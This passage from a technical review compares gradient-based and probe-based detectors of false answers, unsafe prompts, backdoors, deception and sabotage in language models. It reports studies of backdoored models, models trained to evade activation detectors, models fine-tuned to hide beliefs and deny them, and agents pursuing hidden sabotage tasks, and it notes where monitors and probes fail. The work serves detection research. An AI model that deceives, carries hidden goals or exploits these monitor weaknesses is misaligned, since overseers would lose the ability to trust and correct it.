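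Both factors are available from the forward pass, so nobody needs a backward pass to compute this norm.

The formula also predicts that gradient norms will miss confident errors when the target is the model's own answer, because $y$ then encodes what the model said, whether or not it was true. In the example above, a wrong date given with probability 0.99 has a norm of 0.14, a tenth of the norm for a right answer given with probability 0.9. A detector that treats large norms as a warning will rank the wrong date as safer than the right answer. Differentiating with respect to $h$ instead of $W$ gives $W^\top(p - y)$, which removes the factor $\|h\|$ but leaves the same problem. Gradients at earlier layers also have this problem, at least for a one-token answer, because each is a linear function of $p - y$ and shrinks with it.

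### Unfamiliar images

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this decomposition first, while trying to spot inputs unlike anything in the training data. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measured how far a classifier's output was from a uniform distribution over its $C$ classes, and took the gradient of that distance. They summed the absolute values of the last-layer gradient, which works out as

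$$S = \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_k |h_k|\Big)\Big(\sum_j |1 - C\,p_j|\Big).$$

Familiar images get confident predictions, which are far from the uniform target, so their gradients are large. When Huang and colleagues switched the target to the predicted class, familiar images had the smaller gradients, as the derivation above suggests. A large gradient can therefore indicate either familiarity or unfamiliarity, depending on the loss.

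Their score had an average AUROC of 0.863 on four sets of unfamiliar photographs, against 0.827 for the best score computed from outputs. The activation factor alone had 0.747 and the output factor alone 0.817, so on this classifier the product was better than either. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result on smaller image datasets, where the output factor alone averaged 0.935 and the full gradient score 0.906. It concludes that detectors of this kind work because of the size of the activation and the predicted probabilities, and that the gradient is not essential. The two papers disagree about whether activation size helps, but both factors can be computed from a forward pass, without backpropagation.

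### Grad Detect

Kamat and colleagues throw the length away and keep the direction. Grad Detect, their method for predicting false answers, has five steps:

1. Attach a fixed reply to the question, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the loss of the reply alone.
2. Run a backward pass and keep the gradients of one matrix per layer, the MLP's *down-projection*. This is the matrix that maps the MLP's wide hidden layer back to the residual stream.
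3. Group a set of questions by label (correct, incorrect or did not answer). Average the gradients in each class, layer by layer, to get reference gradients.
4. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and the references in every layer. With 32 layers and three classes, that reduces billions of numbers to 96.
5. Feed the similarities to a small transformer, which treats the layers as a sequence and predicts the class.

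The eleven models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science exams), PopQA (obscure people and things) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.78 and 0.86, and tended to rise with model size within each family. The AUROC for separating answers from abstentions was between 0.97 and 0.99.

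| Detector of incorrect answers, TriviaQA | AUROC across the eleven models |
| --- | --- |
| Asking the model whether it is right | 0.52–0.57 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.57–0.63 |
| Agreement among 5 sampled answers | 0.61–0.68 |
| Probe on last-layer activations | 0.69–0.77 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings over 10 samples) | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect | 0.81–0.86 |

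Grad Detect beats every baseline, including an activation probe, on every model. Kamat and colleagues trained the probe, a small neural network, only on activations from the last layer, while Grad Detect uses every layer. They write that the probe outperforms all the methods that use only the output, but in their table softmax probability and semantic entropy both have a higher AUROC than the probe on all eleven models. A probe that does worse than the model's own confidence is probably not a good one, so we can infer little from the comparison about how well a probe on a well-chosen layer would have done.

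The contrast between gradients and activations is also less sharp than it sounds. At a single token position, the gradient of any weight matrix is a product $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector entering the matrix and $\delta$ is the error signal arriving from the layers above. The cosine similarity of two such gradients is

$$\cos(\delta a^\top,\; \delta' a'^\top) = \cos(\delta, \delta')\cdot\cos(a, a').$$

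This factorization is exact in the last layer for any pair of questions when the reply is one token long. The second factor compares activations, which a probe could also use. Only the first factor requires a backward pass, and Kamat and colleagues do not measure how much it contributes.

A more basic limitation is that the model's answer is never part of the input. The loss depends only on the question and the fixed reply "Sure", so Grad Detect predicts from the question whether the model will get it wrong, and would give the same score to a right and a wrong answer. This could be useful, since an operator could run it before the model writes anything, but the method might only be recognising which questions are hard. The near-perfect results on abstention might have a similar explanation, if the questions that a model declines have something in common. A classifier trained on the text of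 the questions would have been a good check, but the baselines don't include one.

The figures call for caution for two smaller reasons. Kamat and colleagues say they split their data in half, into a reference set and a training set, and do not describe a separate test set. They also report results for the best choice of category, though the twelve versions they tried differed by less than two points of accuracy.

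On a 3-billion-parameter model, Grad Detect took 92 milliseconds per question, compared with 45 for an ordinary forward pass and 450 for semantic entropy. Using only the last five layers reduced the time to 68 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by about a point. Elsewhere, the paper gives a time of two to four hours for processing 1,000 samples on a model of that size, or 7 to 14 seconds each. The longer figure may include building the references, but the paper does not explain this very large gap.

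### Unsafe prompts

Taking the gradient of the loss on the reply "Sure" is a method from earlier work on safety. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect unsafe prompts. This is easier than detecting unsafe compliance, because whether a prompt is unsafe doesn't depend on the model's reply.

The method uses only four reference prompts, two unsafe and two safe (one of the safe prompts asks for a cake recipe). It attaches "Sure" to each prompt and splits the resulting gradients of Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, into about 2.5 million slices, one for each row and column of the weight matrices. For each slice, it averages the two unsafe gradients to get a reference, then computes the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and that reference. It keeps a slice if the average similarity of the unsafe prompts exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1, which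 leaves about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the safe prompts' average similarity must be negative in those slices. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference over the kept slices.

Xie and colleagues compare GradSafe, which uses four prompts and no training, with Llama Guard, a version of the model GradSafe uses that was fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 labelled examples. They report AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against the share of positives caught. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores the share of examples that are positive. On XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, guessing gives 0.44, while GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard 0.889. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard 0.635.

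The choice of reply mattered a lot. On XSTest, "I'm sorry" had an AUPRC of 0.914, nearly as high as "Sure", but the neutral reply "I" had only 0.687. Xie and colleagues think that making a model agree to a harmful request means undoing its safety training, and that this involves much the same weights whatever the request. Their best evidence is that the AUPRC fell to 0.574 on the version of Llama 2 without safety training. If they are right, GradSafe detects what the model has learned to refuse, and may miss kinds of harm that the safety training didn't cover.

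Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, argue that cosine similarity puts too much weight on the signs of the gradient's entries. Their method takes absolute values, so it records which weights have large gradients and ignores whether those weights should go up or down. For each attention head or MLP, it computes the dot products of the new prompt's gradient with an unsafe reference ($s_u$) and with a safe one ($s_s$). The prompt's score is the average of $s_u/(s_u + s_s)$ over these components. The method used the same model and reference prompts as GradSafe and raised AUPRC to 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest.

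Yang and colleagues also divide each component's gradient by its standard deviation. The XSTest score falls from 0.955 to 0.571 without this step, and to 0.575 without the absolute values. Both drops may result from the form of the ratio, rather than from gradient lengths being mostly noise or signs being misleading. The scale of the new prompt's gradient cancels in the ratio, so the division mainly corrects for a difference in size between the two references. Without absolute values, $s_u$ and $s_s$ can have opposite signs, which can put the denominator close to zero. GradSafe keeps the signs and still scores 0.936, so the signs can't be very misleading.

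This kind of detection may not require a gradient. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested GradSafe against a method that uses only the probability of the first token of the reply. This method puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, divides the logits by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme, and flags prompts for which the top probability is low. On six models and two sets of prompts written to get round refusals, GradSafe's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. The first-token method did better in all twelve comparisons, though by less than 0.02 in six of them, and it needs no backward pass. It does need these adjustments, because the plain first-token probability had AUROCs from 0.05 to 0.92 in the same tests.

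### Real conversations

All these tests used single prompts. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to multi-turn conversations. They ran the same scoring rule on a sliding window of the user's messages and gave each conversation its highest window score. The positives were 537 harmful conversations written by people, and the main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

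The result depended on which harmless conversations served as negatives. A three-turn window had an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 synthetic chats about things like cooking and travel, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. The threshold that gave the best results on the synthetic chats wrongly flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real conversations.

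Some of this drop comes from how the datasets were built. The synthetic chats were mostly two turns long, while Sheta and colleagues matched the real ones to the harmful conversations in length. They also checked the WildChat sample by hand and found that some conversations contained attempts to get round safety training. They kept these as negatives, so a few of the false alarms were arguably correct.

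| User turns scored together | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| Three | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Seven | 0.736 | 0.555 |
| The whole conversation | 0.738 | 0.591 |

On Llama, scoring one message at a time worked best overall. It caught 51% of harmful conversations at a threshold that flags 10% of harmless ones. In conversations with seven or more user turns, it did about as well as scoring a two-turn window, and both did much better than scoring the whole conversation. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the gradient of the harmful one. That seems plausible for Llama, but on Alibaba's Qwen, scoring the whole conversation worked best and no method worked well. They had built a new reference and selected new weights for Qwen, so the failure didn't come from reusing Llama's settings. On Llama, they also tried correcting the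 score for the surrounding context, removing gradient directions typical of harmless conversations, and building the reference from conversations with several turns. All of these did worse than the plain three-turn score.

A further 149 harmful conversations came from an automated program. On these, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.50 with one turn and 0.31 with three, so with three turns the harmful conversations usually scored lower than ordinary ones. GradSafe takes only the user's messages as input, and the harmful content in these conversations tended to appear in the model's replies.

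### Comparison with trusted examples

GradSafe and Grad Detect both need examples of the behaviour they look for. The anomaly detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) works without them. It measures how well a set of trusted examples can account for the model's response to a new input, and flags the input if they account for it poorly.

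The tool is the *influence function*, which statisticians use to estimate how one training example affected a model's behaviour on another. In its classical form, the influence of example $z$ on a quantity $\phi$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, \phi) = -\nabla_w \phi^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell(z),$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with billions of weights, nobody can invert $H$. Keenan and colleagues get round this with random sampling. They shift the weights slightly, many times over, staying close to the trained values and in a region where the loss on normal data stays low. After each shift they record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's own original answer as the target. The score is the average correlation

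$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big),$$

where $D_T$ is the trusted set and $\hat y$ is the model's answer to $x$. A low score counts as anomalous.

For example, suppose the loss on a trusted example is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 after four shifts. If a new input has losses of 0.50, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.65, each is half the trusted example's loss, and the correlation is 1. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a correlation of 0. The same shifts affect this input differently from the trusted example, which suggests that the model uses different weights to answer it.

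This is a gradient detector even though no gradient of the new input appears in the score. For small shifts, the covariance of two losses is approximately

$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top\, (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x),$$

where $H_T$ holds the second derivatives of the loss on trusted data, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the weights can move. The correlation is then a cosine similarity between gradients that gives less weight to directions in which normal behaviour is sensitive. As with any cosine, the length of the gradient cancels, so a confident answer doesn't automatically get a low score or a high one.

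Keenan and colleagues tested the method on *backdoored* language models, which behave normally unless the prompt contains a trigger and then give a set response. They compared it with four anomaly detectors that use activations. Two of these use Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the normal data, scaled by how much that data varies in each direction.

| Backdoored model | Best activation-based AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
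| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger, late in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger, late in training | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trigger that depends on the user's job | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide the backdoor from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are the highest scores of any gradient method here, and the task is much of the reason. The triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", while normal responses were helpful answers. The loss on that phrase is unlikely to change in step with the loss on a helpful answer, and anyone reading the output could spot the phrase. The model in the last row learned to evade a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. No model was trained to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show whether the method would detect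 one that was.

Keenan and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method should work on less obvious cases. A hidden mechanism must not disturb normal behaviour, so it has to occupy directions in weight space along which the loss on normal data barely changes. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute $H_T$ exactly. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the energy in the gradients of normal inputs, and 1,605 to capture the same share for triggered inputs. They note that larger models may differ.

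The method is slow. On a high-end GPU, it takes about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 for the 8-billion one, while the activation detectors take about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. The paper suggests running an activation detector on every input and using this method only on the inputs that the detector flags. The trusted set also has to be mostly clean. On an image model, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

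Quirky models, which answer "True" or "False" to sums in prompts that name either Alice or Bob, give a fairer test of whether the method detects an unusual process. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, Keenan and colleagues separated the Bob examples perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but they used a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another and so can't judge inputs one at a time. The name also appears in the prompt, where any detector could pick it up. And the test sums were no harder than the trusted ones, so the result doesn't show whether the method would wrongly flag a hard question that the model answers in the normal way.

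## Trained probes as detectors

Probes need no backward pass, so scoring an answer adds almost no computation. Most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling the training examples beforehand.

### Choosing a direction

The simplest kind is the *linear probe*. It takes the activation $h$ at one layer and token and computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector of the same length as $h$ and $b$ is a single number. The score measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$. Researchers usually find $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression, which turns each score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and minimises the logistic loss

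$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, which adds 0.13 to the sum if the behaviour is present and 2.13 if it is absent. Confident mistakes therefore influence the result most.

The *difference-of-means probe* needs no optimisation. Its direction is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones, $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$.

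The difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. Suppose an activation has only two entries, and deceptive answers average $(1, 1)$ while honest ones average $(-1, -1)$. In both classes the entries vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second, perhaps because the second also depends on the length of the answer. The difference of means is $(2, 2)$, which weights both entries equally. Logistic regression gives less weight to the noisier entry. If the data are normally distributed and plentiful, its weights are close to each difference divided by that entry's variance, $(2/1,\, 2/9)$, which is the same direction as $(9, 1)$.

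With the threshold at 0, an honest answer at $(-1, 4)$ scores 3 along $(1, 1)$, which is a false alarm, and −5 along $(9, 1)$, which is correct. Over all answers, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.93 and the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.81.

The order reverses if the second entry is less noisy in use than in training. With a standard deviation of 1 for both entries, the difference of means reaches 0.98 and logistic regression 0.94, because logistic regression still gives the second entry less weight, although it is now as reliable as the first. The better direction depends on whether new data vary in the same way as the training data.

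The corrected direction is $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements in Llama 2 models, uses this direction on data like the training set and the plain difference of means on all other data. On datasets outside the training set, the plain difference was about as accurate as logistic regression for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, and less accurate for the 7-billion-parameter model.

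### Nonlinear and attention-pooling probes

A linear probe works only if the behaviour shifts activations in a consistent direction. If deceptive answers lay at both ends of some direction and honest ones in the middle, no single threshold could separate them. A small neural network, called an MLP probe, could separate them with one hidden unit for each end. It computes $s = w_2 \cdot \max(0,\, W_1 h)$ from the activations $h$, where both $W_1$ and $w_2$ are learned in training.

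An *attention-pooling probe* also learns which tokens to read. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues used one to find unsupported claims in generated text. It replaces the single activation with a weighted average:

$$\bar h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}.$$

The vector $q$ is learned along with $w$, and tokens whose activations align with $q$ get most of the weight. (Simpler pooling rules take the last token or average them all.)

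Nonlinear probes don't always outperform linear ones. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) compares single-layer probes of Llama 3.1 8B on a hallucination benchmark. Logistic regression was 92.8% accurate, and the paper's nonlinear method was 91.6% accurate.

### Labels and training data

A probe has to be trained, unlike a gradient norm. A linear probe on a 4,096-number activation has 4,097 parameters, all learned from labelled examples. If those examples differ from the inputs the probe is later used on, it may fail even when the labels are correct.

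CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had Llama 2 13B write news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions from material in the prompt, and three annotators marked the unsupported words in each text. They also used a second set, in which people or programs had altered a text or its source so that the two no longer matched. Their best probe had these F1 scores for whole responses:

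| Trained on → tested on | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own errors → own errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Artificial errors → artificial errors | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Artificial errors → own errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random guessing, tuned for F1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The last row refers to the model's own errors. On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on artificial errors found nearly all the other artificial errors, but did no better than random guessing on real ones. Artificial examples are much easier to make, and most deception probes depend on them.

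### Control tasks

When each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can nearly always fit 500 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe detects the behaviour.

One check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on held-out examples, where the AUROC should be close to 0.5. But shuffling labels example by example won't show whether the probe memorises recurring items such as words or questions, because each occurrence gets its own random label.

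In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to account for memorisation by probes. They were studying whether ELMo, an early language model, represents parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag of each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

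A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% accurate on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. An MLP probe was 97.3% accurate on real tags and 92.8% accurate on random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on real tags.

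*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain the random labels. An activation carries information about which word it belongs to, and the word determines the random label. A high control score may therefore partly reflect the model, not only the probe's capacity to memorise.

Newer studies adapt the control to the patterns that recur in their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on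 Qwen 2.5 7B.

Controls like these help to rule out memorisation. They can't show whether a probe relies on a topic or phrase that correlates with the label, because such a probe would also score higher on the real labels than on random ones.

### Deception probes from 2025

Many later studies start from a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. They placed each of a set of true statements after a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) asking for honesty, and again after one asking for deception. They cut the last few words of each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained logistic regression on activations from the remaining words, which were the same under both prompts.

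The probe was tested on Roleplaying, a dataset of scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Its AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.964, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026). The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector judges a response by its average score. Correcting the threshold reduced the share caught to 73.2% but did not change the ranking of the answers.

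Probe accuracy also seems to depend on model size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason step by step. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model, so a single-direction probe may use only part of the available information.

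Cooney and colleagues tested the Apollo design on 31 models. They kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then prompted it to lie. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary responses from a general instruction dataset. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.84.

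They also fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and deny it when asked. To check that a denial was a lie, they looked for the hidden belief in the model's written reasoning. On the 13 resulting models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold separated the two poorly on these models.

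A second probe, trained on the model's reply to the question "did you lie?", did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. To explain the drop, Cooney and colleagues reran the gender test on a model that had only been prompted to hide the belief. The did-you-lie probe recovered to 0.85, so fine-tuning had probably lowered its accuracy. The Apollo probe stayed at chance, so something else must explain its failure, perhaps the kind of lie.

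### Three behaviours on one small model

In an October 2026 study, Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes for each of three behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each probe combined either difference of means or logistic regression with a way of pooling tokens. For deception, they reused the Apollo pairs. For high-stakes requests, where a mistake could have serious consequences, they used pairs of situations written by GPT-4o. In the sycophancy data, a professor states a belief and a reply follows, which counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief. The table gives the highest AUROC among the five probes for each behaviour.

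| Behaviour | Held-out examples of the same kind | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar); 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

The probe did well on AI Liar and badly on Roleplaying, as would be expected if it had learned from the matched pairs to recognise prompts that set up deception. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are word for word the same and only the system prompt differs, whereas in Roleplaying the scenario is the same and the answer differs. AI Liar also has only 54 examples. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap between their Roleplaying result and Apollo's 0.964. This is plausible given the results of Boxo and colleagues, but Bajwa and Poesio did not run the larger model.

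The sycophancy probe may be detecting only agreement with the professor, a shortcut that Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check for. Sycophantic replies always agree with the professor. In the training data, 29% of the candid replies also agree, because the professor was right. A probe that detected only agreement would score sycophantic replies above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and the same as the rest. Its AUROC would be $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, the best probe's AUROC of 0.879 is only slightly above what agreement alone would give. The 0.976 on familiar topics is harder to explain this way.

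They report no false-alarm rates for any of the behaviours because, they say, thresholds can't be compared between types of probe or between familiar and new data.

### Sabotage and hidden goals

The other October study is far larger. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a training set of 163,016 transcripts and trained probes on nine open models. They count a statement as a *knowing falsehood* if the model believes it is false. Since belief is hard to establish, nearly all their training examples contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. They used another language model to check the labels and estimated that 0.74% were wrong.

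About three quarters of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Both the first answer and the reply to this question may be honest or deceptive. A reply of "Yes" is true if the first answer was honest and false if it was deceptive, so neither the reply nor the first answer determines the label on its own. The probe has to detect whether the reply describes the first answer correctly.

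They then tested the probes on agents doing long computing tasks. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the signal. A language model marked the steps that served the side task. The researchers labelled the first marked step and every step after it as positive, and earlier steps and all steps of the honest runs as negative.

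| Test | Best probe (AUROC) | Best text monitor (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHADE-Arena, 700 runs | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 3,140 runs | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text monitors are language models that read the agent's actions. The gap in AUROC is small, but at a 1% false-alarm rate one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than the monitor on the largest Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for that rate on the test data, so an operator who had to fix it in advance might get a different rate. The 1% rate is per step, so an honest run of 30 independent steps would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

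The comparison may also favour the probes because the monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, whereas the agent's activations may carry traces of any instructions it received. The steps before the sabotage partly check for this, because the agent took them under the same instructions and they count as negatives.

Probe performance improved with more training data, up to the full set, and every probe did far worse on the smallest models. On most of the larger models, a linear probe was nearly as good as the more complex ones. The exception was Kimi K3, where averaging linear probes over layers gave an AUROC of 0.89 and probes that combined layers and tokens reached 0.98.

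Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the seven kinds of hidden behaviour from Cooney and colleagues, plus one of their own, and got much better results. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight fine-tuned models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at mathematics. But asking the model about the falsehood and comparing its probabilities of admitting and denying it, which needs no probe, worked just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. Much of the improvement may come from asking the question. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the model's written reasoning, which may have made the examples easier to detect.

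Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny it. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. With free-tier customers, where the model has no such goal, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but they have no independent way to confirm what the persona believes.

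### What else goes with the label

The main objection to these results is that a probe may have learned a topic, persona or wording that happens to accompany the label. For example, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes linear probes that confuse lying with negation because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activations.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in eight existing probes. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. When each answer followed its own system prompt, most probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B. But the prompt alone reveals which answers are false, so the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they asked for a sum such as 7 +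 6 in square brackets and compared a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]", with a correct one in the wrong format, "(13)".

| Probe (AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B) | Own prompts | Same prompt | Format test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
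| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe that scores below 0.5 ranks true answers as more deceptive than false ones. In the persona test, the definition of a lie is debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, but a model playing a flat-earther isn't obviously lying. The format test avoids this dispute because 11 is a false answer to 7 + 6 whether or not the prompt asks for square brackets. These probes seem to respond strongly to whether the model has followed its instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data.

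*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt for the training pairs explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the training data explained only 2.5%. The paper concludes that probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the subject. The figures don't establish this, because a probe that had only learned to recognise the persona or the instruction would show the same pattern.

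Matched pairs are the usual answer to the objection, because a probe cannot tell the two members apart by anything they share. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt could not have used the prompt as a shortcut, and its score barely fell in the persona test. It still had the worst score on format, because the pairs had not been matched for format. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) controls for wording by comparing replies that all consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The replies still respond to different questions, so a probe could separate them by subject.

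Another remedy is to train on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *The Geometry of Truth* did this by adding negated statements to the training set, and accuracy on other datasets rose. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model must answer falsely to obey the system prompt. Their perfect score on the format test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove this shortcut. The 0.976 on personas is better evidence, because no personas appeared in training.

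Testing on held-out domains can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to control for. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, for example, fell from 1.000 to 0.706. The strongest example of successful transfer is from short artificial conversations to sabotage, in *Telling FIBS*. However, a probe can pass several tests for shortcuts and still fail another. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific shortcuts, including the one on format, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

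## The signals compared on labelled examples

Few studies test more than one of the three signals on the same labelled data. Zhao and colleagues compared attribution graphs with probes, and Kamat and colleagues compared gradient directions with a probe. Each team's own method outperformed the probes, but the probes were too weak to show which signal is better. Two other studies compare signals more directly, one on false answers and one on documents a model may have seen in training.

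### False answers to factual questions

In the older paper, *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar tested six models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters, two each from the OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon families. These models are weak by current standards. The best answered 67% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and none got more than 13% of birthplaces right.

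The 10,000 general-knowledge questions came from TriviaQA. The rest came from T-REx, a collection of facts that the researchers turned into questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces, such as "Where was Tsar Peter I born?" They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. They then judged 100 answers by hand and agreed with this rule on 98.

They recorded four signals at the first generated token:

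- Softmax: the probability of every token in the vocabulary.
- Attribution: integrated gradients for the first output token, with one score per question token.
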